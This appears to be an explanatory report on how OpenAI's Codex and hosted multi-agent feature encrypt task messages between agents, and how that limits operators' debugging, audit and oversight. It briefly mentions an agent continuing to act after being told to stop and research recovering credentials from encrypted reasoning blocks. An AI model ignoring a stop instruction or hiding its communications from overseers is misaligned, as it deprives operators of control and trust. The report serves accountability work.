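# Auditing AI agents whose task and message traces are encrypted or removed from logs

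## What an agent's trace contains and who can read it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A coding agent, for instance, can read files, run commands and edit source code on a developer's machine. The trace of a run is the ordered record of its prompts, messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. An agent program such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves a copy of the trace, called the session file, on the user's machine.

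Both the operator and the provider have an interest in this record. The operator is the developer or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The provider is the company that runs the model on its servers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When an operator opens a session file, one field may contain readable text (plaintext) and the next a long, unreadable string (ciphertext) that only someone with the key can turn back into text.

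### One coding task, layer by layer

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small task through Codex. A developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a code repository. The client, the part of Codex on the developer's machine, assembles a prompt and sends it to OpenAI's server, where the model runs. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here, the request is to run the command that prints the README. The client runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, in this case that it has added the diagram.

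Bolin's example has a single agent. Suppose that agent instead splits the work by starting a second agent and sending it this text: "Read the server code and list the components that exchange data. Do not edit any file." The first agent is called the parent agent, the second is the subagent, and the text is the delegation message. The subagent then runs its own loop, with its own tool calls, and returns a list that the parent uses to draw the diagram. The trace now has six layers.

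| Layer | In the README task | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The request for a diagram, with standing instructions | Developer, client and provider |
| Reasoning | Notes on what to look at first | The model, for its own later use |
| Delegation message | "Read the server code and list the components…" | Parent agent |
| Tool call | The command that prints the README | Parent agent or subagent |
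| Result | The text of the README; the subagent's list | The tool, or the subagent |
| Final answer | A message that the diagram is in place | Parent agent |

In the top layer, Codex supplements the developer's sentence with a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer, and the current working directory. Bolin explains that the server also adds a system message, whose content the server controls. So the operator's own file never held quite everything the model received, even before anyone encrypted a delegation message.

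Real runs can have many more delegation messages than this one. OpenAI offers developers a multi-agent feature in which the parent, named `/root`, can start subagents, which can start their own. By default, three subagents can be active at once, and there is no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents. Three of the six available actions send text from one agent to another: `spawn_agent` starts a subagent with a first task, `followup_task` gives an existing one more work, and `send_message` passes on information. The other three wait for, interrupt or list agents. A parent can also choose how much of its own conversation to pass down, so the delegation message may be only part of a subagent's input.

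Each layer comes with metadata, meaning data about a message other than its content. OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for its agent-hosting service, describes a command record with fields for the command, directory, duration, exit code and output. The record of a new subagent has fields for the agent that requested it, the model it should use and the task, which may be plaintext or ciphertext. OpenAI's multi-agent documentation includes an example with the readable task name `agent_a` beside an encrypted message. An operator can learn from that record that `/root` started `agent_a`, but not what `/root` asked it to do.

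### Debugging, audit and oversight

Whether the missing layer matters depends on what the reader wants the trace for. Suppose the README comes back with a diagram but without its installation instructions, and the commands in the trace show that the subagent deleted them.

If a run fails after a subagent rewrites a file, a developer debugging it needs to know whether the parent asked for the rewrite or told the subagent to leave the file alone. In the first case the developer needs to fix how the parent writes tasks, and in the second, how subagents follow them. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) presents the difficulty of telling these cases apart as the main practical drawback of encrypted delegation messages, because the developer can still read the subagent's commands, output and code changes, but not the instruction that came before them. The developer can often run the task again with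 more logging, and a partial record may be enough to find the fault.

An auditor has to establish what was done and on whose authority. The developer asked for a diagram and nobody asked for a deletion, so the auditor has to trace the authority for the deletion from the user's request, through the parent agent, to the subagent's command. The delegation message connects the request to the command. Running the task again may not reproduce that message, because the model may well write a different one. The record also has to convince someone who was not there and who may have reason to doubt the operator. Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, calls Codex's encrypted delegation a compliance liability for a similar reason, because the developer can no longer inspect the chain of delegation in the session log.

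Overseers decide whether to stop or correct a run, so their work is time-sensitive. An overseer who reads the delegation message before the subagent acts can prevent the deletion, whereas reading it the next day is an audit. Overseers may also need to read several exchanges together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop, a fault that may show only across several interactions.

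The overseer can be an automated system, and someone other than the operator can run it. In the same announcement, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine a customer's content across related interactions and OpenAI's staff receive only a signal about the type of activity. Such a signal might justify suspending an account, but it would be of little use to an auditor who wants to know which agent ordered a deletion.

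### Four kinds of encryption

To say that a trace is encrypted is to say very little until one knows who holds the key.

**Encryption in transit** prevents anyone tapping the network between two machines from reading the text they exchange. The sender and the receiving server can still read it, and a subcontractor may run that server. For example, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses within the region. The protection ends when the text arrives, so it does not affect the session file.

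**Encryption at rest** protects a stored copy from anyone who takes the disk without the key. The key holder, and any system the key holder authorises, can still read everything. For text on a provider's servers, the key holder is ordinarily the provider. OpenAI also offers Enterprise Key Management (EKM), which lets customers use a key from their own key-management service to encrypt the key that encrypts the data. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, the customer must grant OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt. The customer controls that permission, but OpenAI's systems can read the content for as long as it stands.

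OpenAI makes a stronger claim for the storage it was developing as part of Private Safety Processing. It says the customer controls the keys, OpenAI's staff have no copy, and only automated systems process the content.

**End-to-end encryption**, as used in private messaging apps, gives keys to the two parties to a conversation but not to anyone who carries their messages. The term fits hosted models badly because the provider's server is one of the two ends. The model needs plaintext to work on, so the provider's machines can read what the operator sends. A provider can still limit who on its side has access. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses two techniques for this: confidential computing, which isolates a running program from the people who administer the machine, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which program is running.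 Tetali describes the area as open and lists software updates and incident handling among the difficulties.

**Encryption under a key that only the provider holds** is the kind that matters most for delegation messages. The operator has the ciphertext on disk but, unlike someone who encrypts their own disk, cannot read it. Only the provider can. An auditor hired by the operator cannot read it either, nor can a thief who steals the operator's laptop.

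Some customers use zero data retention, an option under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. For these customers, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. The operator has only the ciphertext, so neither side can read an old message alone. If the operator deletes the session file, neither can recover the message.

The provider may still hold data from other customers' sessions. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API, the interface through which programs such as Codex call its models, stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from business customers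 who want to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An operator can tell from the ciphertext in a session file what it cannot read, but not what the provider still has.

### The encrypted round trip

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains how a conversation can depend on reasoning text that the client cannot read. Its example is a user who asks about the weather in Paris.

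1. The client sends the question, switches storage off and asks for the reasoning in encrypted form.
2. The model runs on the plaintext question. It writes some reasoning and then a request to call a weather function.
3. The server encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the tool call. The tool call stays readable, because the client has to carry it out.
4. The client stores both items, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.
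5. The client sends the whole conversation back, with the ciphertext unchanged.
6. The server decrypts the reasoning in memory, without writing it to disk, and puts the plaintext into the model's prompt.
7. The model runs and writes its answer. The server discards the decrypted text and encrypts any new reasoning before it leaves.

The model processes plaintext every time it runs. The data is encrypted only while it is sent to the client, stored there and sent back. This round trip does not use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

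Providers return the reasoning to the client because the model does better when it gets that reasoning back. OpenAI reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, when the client includes earlier reasoning. The provider could get the same benefit by storing the conversation and giving the client an identifier to send with later requests, which the Responses API also supports. But a provider that stores the conversation cannot also promise zero data retention, and Bolin gives this as a reason why Codex sends the full history each time. Encrypting the reasoning lets the conversation continue while the client keeps the only lasting copy.

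Data retention alone explains why the client holds the reasoning, but not why the reasoning is encrypted. If the provider is to store nothing, the client must carry the reasoning, but it could carry it as plaintext. Encryption also withholds the text from the person whose machine stores it. OpenAI is open about withholding reasoning from users, who see it only in summarised form, "for safety".

OpenAI was using the round trip for reasoning by May 2025. It then applied it to compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter equivalent when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) fills up. At first, the Codex user typed a command, the model wrote a summary in ordinary prose, and the conversation continued from that summary. By January 2026, Codex was using a dedicated service that instead returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque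 and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on its developer forum, the user's messages are kept word for word, while a single encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

Compaction changes what the client sends to the model, but not necessarily what the client has saved. A program that writes each item to disk as it arrives will still have the readable tool calls from before the compaction, while one that saves only the current conversation will lose them. OpenAI tells developers that they can drop the older items to keep requests small, which is sensible for speed but removes records that anyone using the request history as an audit log would need.

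In June 2026 OpenAI extended the pattern to delegation messages in Codex. The server encrypts the task the parent writes, the client stores the ciphertext and sends it back when it starts the subagent, and the server decrypts it for the subagent's model. *Codex Is Still Open Source* points out that reasoning stays inside one model's work, while a delegation message causes another agent to act. OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers goes further than Codex because it also encrypts messages from subagents to the parent and doesn't provide reasoning summaries. Some text is still readable, since OpenAI's sample programs print what a subagent writes as ordinary output, under the subagent's name.

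### Encrypted, empty, summarised or never recorded

An operator may be unable to find a message in a session file for any of four reasons, and the chance of ever reading it depends on the reason.

An encrypted field shows that a message existed, and someone with the key could still recover it exactly. If a field is empty, there may have been no message, or the program may have stored it elsewhere or dropped it. Vaughan reports that Codex now writes the ciphertext of a delegation message to a field named `encrypted_content` and leaves the ordinary `content` field blank. A monitoring tool that reads only `content` would find an empty string, and its user might conclude that the parent agent had sent nothing.

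OpenAI's guide to reasoning has an example of the same problem. A user asks a model for a joke, and the record of the reply includes a reasoning item with an empty summary. The usage figures, in another part of the file, show that 128 of the reply's 148 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) were reasoning. Those figures are the only sign that most of what the model wrote is missing from the visible record.

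A summary leaves out whatever the person or program that wrote it chose to omit, but it is easy to mistake for the original because it is readable. If the log of the README task kept only "asked subagent to list server components" from the delegation message, that summary would be accurate and good enough for a progress display. But it would omit "Do not edit any file", the one sentence that the dispute about the deleted instructions depends on.

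If the program never recorded the message, no field in the log shows that it is missing. The operator can only infer the gap from other evidence, such as a subagent that starts running commands with no recorded task. Zero data retention is designed to leave no record on the provider's side, so an operator who has kept no readable copy can't get one from OpenAI.

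## How OpenAI's Codex came to hide the tasks given to subagents

Until June 2026, Codex kept delegation messages readable by default. When a parent agent started a subagent, Codex saved the task text in the session file, where the developer could read it later. *Codex Is Still Open Source* points to a surviving example in issue 25458, an earlier report on Codex that includes a log with readable task text.

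OpenAI develops the open-source Codex client in public on the code-hosting site GitHub, so outsiders can date much of what happened next. GitHub calls a proposed change to the code a pull request, which becomes part of the code when a maintainer merges it. A bug report or complaint is called an issue. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues, and searching by number is the quickest way to find the originals.

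### The change of 5 June

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI merged pull request 26210, "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". Codex had two versions of its multi-agent protocol, the set of tools and record formats through which its agents give each other work: MultiAgentV1 and the newer MultiAgentV2. The pull request changed only MultiAgentV2. It encrypts the message argument of the three tools that carry text between agents: `spawn_agent`, `followup_task` and `send_message`.

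*Codex Is Still Open Source* gives one task as it appeared in the local log before the change and after it:

```
Before:  {"message": "Review the authentication changes and report regressions."}
After:   {"message": "<ciphertext>"}
```

Here `<ciphertext>` stands for a long unreadable string. Codex also keeps an `InterAgentCommunication` record for each message between agents, with the `content` field blank and the ciphertext in `encrypted_content`. Vaughan (2026) adds in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* that the ciphertext stays in the history and the session file and survives compaction.

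Codex's client is open source, but changing its code can't recover the plaintext task, because the server encrypts the task before the client receives it. If the client received the plaintext and didn't save it, a developer could add the missing logging.

The rest of the subagent's work stayed readable. In the README task, the developer would still see the subagent start, read the server code, delete the instructions and return its list of components. The sentence "Do not edit any file" would be encrypted, so the developer could not tell whether the parent had written it.

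### From an option to a requirement

The change reached users in Codex version 0.138.0, which Vaughan dates to 8 June. At first it affected only people who had MultiAgentV2 switched on. On 13 June the developer ignatremizov filed a bug report, *Regression* (issue 28058), complaining that the encrypted messages had removed the readable audit trail of tasks. The report describes the affected versions as those after 0.137.0 that include the pull request and enable MultiAgentV2, which agrees with Vaughan's release number. It also confirms the pull request's merge date and title. It proposed storing a readable copy beside the encrypted one. By mid-July more than 20 people had endorsed it.

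Operators who disliked the new behaviour could, in principle, keep using the old protocol, but within a month this stopped working for some models because the model's settings overrode the user's configuration. Issue 31097 is titled "[CLI] GPT-5.5 forces MultiAgentV2 despite disable and hides documented custom-agent controls". Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook*, dates the issue to 4 July and says that it covers GPT-5.6 Sol as well as GPT-5.5. According to Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, the switch for Sol is in the model's metadata, which Codex reads to determine how to run the model.

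Vaughan dates the decisive change later, to 14 July, when OpenAI released version 0.144.4. In *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* he writes that this version included a model catalogue that made MultiAgentV2 mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Elsewhere he says that the encryption then became "unavoidable". But some users had met the forced setting before that release, since issue 31097 predates it by ten days and Hyrax mentions a discussion on 11 July in which developers were already sharing workarounds. Users could also avoid the encryption by choosing GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of the family, which stayed on MultiAgentV1 with readable tasks. The dates would be consistent if the setting first reached some users through model metadata and was then built into the program in 0.144.4, but neither Vaughan nor Hyrax establishes that.

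The sources disagree about GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, published on 15 July, reports that the switch meant to turn off encryption did not work for GPT-5.5 for a while, and that OpenAI has "apparently" since returned the model to the readable path. Two days later, Vaughan's table of models still listed GPT-5.5 as forced onto MultiAgentV2. The Decoder's account is more likely to be right because it covers both the forced setting and its reversal, whereas Vaughan's evidence, issue 31097, predates any reversal. However, the word "apparently" suggests that OpenAI had not confirmed the change to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 sessions from that summer are therefore likely to include some with ciphertext and others with plaintext, so auditors need to check each file rather than rely on the model's name.

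A French report, *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, wrongly describes Sol and Terra as versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own documentation uses the name `gpt-5.6-sol`.

In mid-July, an operator's choice of model determined what the operator's log contained. A team could switch from Luna to Sol to get better code, change nothing else, and lose the text of its delegation messages. An operator would have no reason to expect this from a configuration setting called "model". Two developers running the same version of Codex on the same project could also produce session files of which only one was fit for an audit, if they chose different models.

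### Task previews and failed decryption

OpenAI made a second change on 14 July. Vaughan reports that pull request 33030, merged that day, removed task content from the output of `list_agents`, a tool that Codex agents use to list the agents currently in the tree. *Codex Is Still Open Source* describes a code change with the same effect, titled "Clear encrypted agent task previews", and takes it as proof that OpenAI deliberately removed the readable task from the program rather than just hiding it on screen.

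The conclusion is right, but the second change adds little evidence for it. Since 5 June the client had held only ciphertext for these tasks, so a preview of an encrypted task could not show readable text. Clearing the preview removes a string that neither the user nor an agent calling `list_agents` can use. For MultiAgentV2, pull request 26210 had already hidden the tasks' contents from readers. Pull request 33030 may have deprived auditors of a small piece of metadata, the sign in the agent list that a given agent had been assigned a task.

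The Decoder reports that, according to several developers, the handoff to a subagent sometimes failed because the content could not be decrypted. How often this happened is unknown. It also happened when the parent and subagent used the same model, so incompatible ciphertext between different models can't be the whole explanation.

This kind of failure did not exist under the old protocol, which had no decryption step. It is also awkward to repair, because a developer whose subagent fails to start can no longer copy a readable task from the log and pass it on manually. The developer can ask the parent to write the task again, but the new task may differ from the original, and the developer could not compare the two.

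### The hosted multi-agent feature, field by field

The multi-agent feature that OpenAI offers developers through the Responses API is separate from Codex. Much of the public discussion treats the two as the same, but they differ in ways that matter when reading logs.

In Codex, the client on the developer's machine starts each subagent by passing the ciphertext back to OpenAI's server. The client could decline to forward the message, but it would have to decide without being able to read it. In the hosted feature, the server starts the subagents itself. The developer's application receives a record of each such action, with instructions not to carry it out or send back a result, so it cannot approve a delegation before it takes effect. It can still refuse a subagent's request to use a tool that the application runs.

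The two products also differ in which models they cover. In July, OpenAI's guide to the hosted feature, *Multi-agent*, listed all GPT-5.6 models as supported, including Luna. Luna's subagent tasks were therefore encrypted in the hosted feature but readable in Codex. By 22 November, OpenAI had added GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol to the list, but the guide's example records had not changed.

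Those records follow one delegation from start to finish, with one record for each step. The parent, `/root`, starts a subagent called `agent_a`, the server confirms the start, and the subagent later sends a message back.

| Record | Field | Value in the example | What an operator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | `action` | `spawn_agent` | An agent asked for a new subagent |
| Call | `agent` | `/root` | Which agent asked |
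| Call | `call_id` | `call_spawn_a` | Which result belongs to this call |
| Call | `task_name` | `agent_a` | The label the parent chose |
| Call | `fork_turns` | `all` | How much of its conversation the parent passed on |
| Call | `message` | Ciphertext | That there was a task, but not what it was |
| Result | `call_id` | `call_spawn_a` | That this is the result of the call above |
| Result | `output` | `/root/agent_a` | Where the new subagent sits in the tree |
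| Message | `author` | `/root/agent_a` | Who sent the message |
| Message | `recipient` | `/root` | Who received it |
| Message | `content` | Ciphertext | That there was a message, but not what it was |

An operator can reconstruct a fair amount from the paths, the `fork_turns` field and the task names. The paths show how the agents are nested, so `/root/reviewer/tester` must be the subagent of a subagent. If the parent passed on its whole conversation, as a `fork_turns` value of `all` suggests, then the subagent had the user's original request, and an auditor can establish this without decrypting anything. The task name may also help, but the parent chooses it and doesn't have to make it descriptive. An agent called `list_components` has probably been told to list some components, while the name `agent_a` gives no indication of the task.

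Several features of the format can mislead a program that reads these records, or the person who writes it.

The call stores the task name, the `fork_turns` value and the encrypted message together in one field, `arguments`, as a single string that a program has to parse. A logging tool that discards `arguments` because it contains ciphertext would also lose the task name and the `fork_turns` value, which are readable.

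The `agent` field names the agent that made the call in a call record, but the recipient in a message record. The example message comes from `/root/agent_a`, yet its `agent` field is `/root`, so a tool that sorts records by this field would group the subagent's message with the parent's records. OpenAI tells developers to use `author` and `recipient` to determine a message's direction.

The example message also has no `call_id`, which only ties a call to the server's confirmation of that call. If the parent gives one subagent a task and then a follow-up task, and gets two messages back, the paths show that both came from the same subagent. The operator would normally read the messages to see which one answers which task, but here would have to infer it from their order.

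None of the three records includes a timestamp, so an operator who wants to know when a delegation happened has to note when each record arrived.

Finally, different ways of collecting the records may not give the same results. A response arrives as a stream of events, with a done event for each finished item and a last event containing the completed response. According to a comment in OpenAI's November sample code, the completed response includes items from the hosted agents "that may not appear as individual" done events. The TypeScript sample therefore saves the items from the completed response, but the Python sample collects them one by one as they finish. A developer who copies the Python version for an audit log may miss some of the hosted agents' items, which the log is meant to record.

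The hosted feature limits what the operator can read in two further ways. It provides no reasoning summaries, which might have mentioned why the parent split up the work, so the operator loses both the instruction and its nearest substitute. It also runs compaction automatically, separately for the parent and for each subagent. Developers can change the threshold at which compaction starts, but they cannot call the separate compaction service, so they have less control over when an encrypted item replaces a stretch of conversation in what the model receives.

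The guide doesn't make clear whether `list_agents` returns an agent's task in readable form in the hosted feature. The July and November versions both list a `last_task_message` field for each agent, but neither shows an example of its contents. It would be odd for OpenAI to encrypt a task in one record and leave it readable in another, and the pull request that cleared the previews in Codex suggests that OpenAI noticed the issue there. But Codex is a different product, and a developer can check the hosted feature by calling `list_agents`.

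### Which direction is hidden

The reports from July and the guide seem to contradict each other. *Codex Is Still Open Source* and Vaughan both report that the encryption covers what the parent tells the subagent but leaves the subagent's results readable. The guide's example of an encrypted message goes from subagent to parent, and the guide's sample programs print what subagents write as ordinary text.

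The July reports and the guide differ partly because the reports were about Codex and the guide is about the hosted feature. The other reason is that encryption depends on the channel an agent uses, not on the direction of the message. The operator gets ciphertext when an agent passes text to another agent through one of the messaging tools, and plaintext when an agent writes ordinary output. The encryption looks as if it ran in one direction because parents mostly use the messaging tools to communicate with their subagents, while subagents mostly write ordinary output.

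According to the standing instructions that OpenAI publishes and its server gives to every subagent, a hosted subagent's final answer goes straight to its parent. The answer therefore appears once as readable output under the subagent's name and, it seems, again as an encrypted message to `/root`. The two should contain the same words, but an operator cannot confirm this without the key.

| Text | Codex with MultiAgentV2 | Hosted feature |
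|---|---|---|
| Task from parent to subagent | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Anything sent with `send_message` | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Subagent's tool calls and results | Readable | Readable when the developer's application runs the tool |
| Subagent's ordinary output | Readable | Readable |
| Subagent's final answer, as the parent receives it | Readable | Encrypted, with a readable counterpart in the output |

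The second row may not cover everything a Codex subagent sends to its parent. Pull request 26210 encrypts the message argument of `send_message` regardless of who calls it, and Vaughan describes the tool as serving communication between parent and child. If the tool works as the pull request implies, a subagent that uses it to report a problem halfway through a task would send that warning in ciphertext, even though its final result is readable. The July reports focus on the tasks parents send to subagents and give no example of a subagent sending such a message to its parent.

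Suppose the subagent that deleted the installation instructions had asked its parent, "The README has to be restructured first, may I remove the old sections?", and the parent had replied "Yes". Both messages would be unreadable in either product. The log would show only that the subagent started, exchanged two messages with its parent, deleted some text and returned a list.

### What OpenAI has said

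OpenAI gave no reason for the change in the pull request. The Decoder reported in mid-July that OpenAI had confirmed the change but not explained it, which left outsiders to guess at motives ranging from preventing distillation to protecting privacy. The guide to the hosted feature says that an `agent_message` carries an encrypted message but gives no further explanation.

The only reply on record is secondhand. Vaughan, whose July articles draw on GitHub and the trade publication InfoWorld, reports that a contributor declined the proposed changes and described the protocol as one that "remains under development". This is weak evidence of OpenAI's position, because a contributor to an open-source project does not necessarily speak for the company that owns it. On 27 July, Vaughan (2026) still listed issue 28058 as open and without an official response from OpenAI.

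The phrase is also odd given OpenAI's own terminology. As of 6 June, OpenAI's Codex manual sorted features by maturity and defined "Under development" as "Not ready for use". The contributor may have meant something looser. But if the label applied, then by mid-July OpenAI was requiring its two larger GPT-5.6 models to use, in Codex, a protocol that it classed as not ready for use. That would make the reported decryption failures and the missing audit trail less surprising. The audit trail might then be an unfinished part of the design that OpenAI could still supply, though the refusal of the proposed changes makes this somewhat less likely.

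This section describes Codex up to version 0.145.0, which OpenAI released on 21 July. Codex changes quickly, and seven numbered versions separate that release from the one that introduced the encryption six weeks earlier. The hosted feature still used encryption on 22 November, but that doesn't show whether Codex did, because OpenAI had already moved one model in Codex onto the encrypted protocol and, it appears, off it again within weeks. An operator on a later version should read its release notes and also check a new session file, since the forced setting for GPT-5.5 became known through a user's bug report.

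OpenAI runs a Compliance Platform for its enterprise customers. If the platform keeps delegation messages in plaintext, an auditor could request them there and would not need the session file. In *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, Vaughan reports that OpenAI has not disclosed whether the platform keeps them.

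## Decide what the encryption is meant to protect

OpenAI has not said why Codex encrypts delegation messages, so an operator who asks for a readable copy cannot tell what OpenAI would lose by agreeing. Vaughan proposes a setting, `encrypted_with_audit`, that would keep the encrypted delivery between models and add a plaintext copy for the operator. He calls the two concerns "orthogonal", which is true if the encryption is only meant to protect messages from outsiders on the network. If it is meant to hide them from the operator, the plaintext copy would defeat its purpose.

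The table lists seven purposes the encryption might serve and the adversary in each case. "Encryption" here means encryption under a key that only the provider holds, and a "readable copy" is one that the operator stores and can open at will.

| Purpose | Adversary | Does the encryption stop this adversary? | Would the operator's readable copy undo the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data and secrets private | Someone who obtains the session file | Partly. The same data may be readable elsewhere in the file | Yes, if the adversary obtains the copy as well |
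| Prevent interception | Someone tapping the network | Yes, but encryption in transit already does | No |
| Continue a conversation without storage by the provider | Someone who gains access to the provider's stored data | It isn't needed. There is no stored data to find | No |
| Prevent tampering | Someone who alters a message on its way to the subagent | Yes, if it includes an integrity check | No, if the subagent still works from the original |
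| Prevent distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities) | A competitor with a customer account | Partly. The rest of the trace is still usable | Yes |
| Keep the provider's prompting methods secret | A competitor or a curious customer | Partly. The effects of a prompt are still visible | Yes, and a few messages may be enough |
| Stop resellers from collecting traffic | A business that relays other people's requests through its own account | Partly. It can still collect everything else | Yes, if the reseller can read the copy |

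The operator wants the same protection as the provider against theft, eavesdropping and tampering, because it could be a victim of any of them. But a provider worried about distillation has to suspect its customers, including the operator.

### Private data in messages between agents

The privacy argument for encryption depends on delegation messages containing private data, which they often do in tests. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent and then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, so anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

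To measure how common this is, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a store of sensitive fields. The median store holds 29 fields, of which the task needs three. For instance, scheduling an appointment requires the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. They ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker, producing 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They then searched the text for sensitive fields, using exact markers, patterns such as card numbers, and a language model that looked for paraphrases.

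| Model | Runs with a leak in the final output | Runs with a leak in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

A single agent leaked private data in its final output in 43.2% of runs, so dividing the work between two agents reduced leaks there. The private data went into the messages instead. In 2,076 pairs (41.7% of the total), the two-agent run's final output was clean, but the messages or the agents' shared memory contained leaks. An audit of final outputs would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper describes the 41.7% as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

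The 68.8% figure is less reliable than the gap between the two columns. In a smaller sample without attacks, run on four popular agent frameworks, messages between agents leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The paper attributes the difference to the scenarios in its main experiment where an attacker tries to extract data. But the rate was 69.3% in the scenarios with no attacker, so attacks can't explain the difference. It is also unclear what the paper counts as a leak. Its formal definition covers only fields that the task does not need, while a table of definitions treats every sensitive field as unauthorised in internal messages, which would make it a leak to pass on the patient's name. The models date from 2024, most of the data is synthetic, and no run had more than two agents. Despite these problems, the finding that every model leaked more in its messages than in its final output still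 holds.

A "leak" in this benchmark means that one agent shared more with another than it should have. Encryption under the provider's key does not prevent this, because the subagent receives the plaintext and can pass it on. In a further sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of them, depending on the model. Codex saves tool calls in readable form. Suppose the parent agent in the README task finds a database password in a configuration file and copies it into the delegation message. A thief who takes the session file cannot read the message, but can read the password in the output of the command that printed the configuration file.

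A more direct remedy requires reading the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed unneeded fields from messages and shared memory before the receiving agent saw them. Over 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. OpenAI could run such a filter on its servers, but an operator whose Codex agents exchange ciphertext cannot. Even if the encryption is meant to protect privacy, it prevents the operator, who is responsible for the data, from using this method to protect it.

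Encryption can also mislead people into thinking their logs are safe to share. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks found in public repositories.

A developer who attaches a session file to a bug report can search the readable fields for passwords and customer names, but must either delete an encrypted field or publish it without knowing what it contains. This applies to encrypted delegation messages as well as encrypted reasoning, whether or not an outsider could recover both in the same way. The safe course is to assume that others can read the ciphertext, and so to delete it before sharing the file. If the file is already public, the safe course is to replace any credentials the agents could have seen.

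A readable copy makes redaction possible, but it also gives attackers another file to steal. The operator can reduce that risk with redaction and access controls, and has the same interest as the provider in doing so.

### Eavesdroppers and metadata

Encryption in transit already covers everything that passes between the Codex client and OpenAI, so someone tapping the network learns little even without the extra encryption of delegation messages. The extra encryption helps when a device along the way decrypts the traffic, as some company firewalls do to inspect it. Keeping a readable copy on the operator's own disk does not expose the messages to someone tapping the network.

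Another part of Codex is designed to resist this adversary. *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (2026) describes the encrypted channels that Codex uses to run work on a remote machine. The two endpoints hold the keys and authenticate each other, and the relays between them cannot read or modify what they carry. An operator who controls an endpoint can still log the plaintext there, so encryption can keep intermediaries out without hiding the traces from the operator.

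No encryption of content hides the metadata, though. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, tested how much an observer could learn from metadata alone in traffic over Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents from different vendors delegate tasks to each other. Dangol assumes that the content is perfectly encrypted. For each message *m*, an observer on the network sees only

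obs(*m*) = (src, dst, *t*, ℓ, *d*)

which stands for the sender, the recipient, the time, the length and the direction. Dangol trained a classifier to infer from these records which of eight types of task the agents were carrying out. Guessing at random would be right one time in eight, an accuracy of 0.125. The classifier reached 0.99. When it saw only the first tenth of each workflow, it still reached 0.70.

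An early guess is valuable to an observer who can act on it before the task is finished. Dangol gives the example of a request for a sanctions-screening agent, followed by calls to agents for payment and contract review, which together suggest a cross-border deal. To put a number on the advantage, Dangol supposes that the observer wants to interfere with one type of task and can afford only a limited number of interventions. If *J* is the number of interventions that hit the right type, the observer's share of the possible gain is

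κ = (*J*<sub>informed</sub> − *J*<sub>random</sub>) / (*J*<sub>perfect</sub> − *J*<sub>random</sub>)

An observer who picks at random scores 0, and one who knows every task type in advance scores 1. The metadata observer scored about 0.90 using only the first fifth of each workflow.

The obvious countermeasures did little on their own. Giving agents a fresh identifier for each interaction lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 0.95, and padding messages and sending them in batches left it at 0.99. Combining the two lowered it to 0.42, still more than three times the accuracy of random guessing.

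These numbers come from a simulation because Dangol found no public collection of real traffic between agents. The study generates workflows from a model and checks their structure against a small capture of real traffic. In the model, each kind of service has its own typical timing and message sizes, which may make classification easier than it would be in the field. Dangol therefore claims only the pattern, not the exact values. The pattern held when Dangol varied the number of task types, the overlap between them and the noise in the timing, with accuracy between 4 and 14 times chance.

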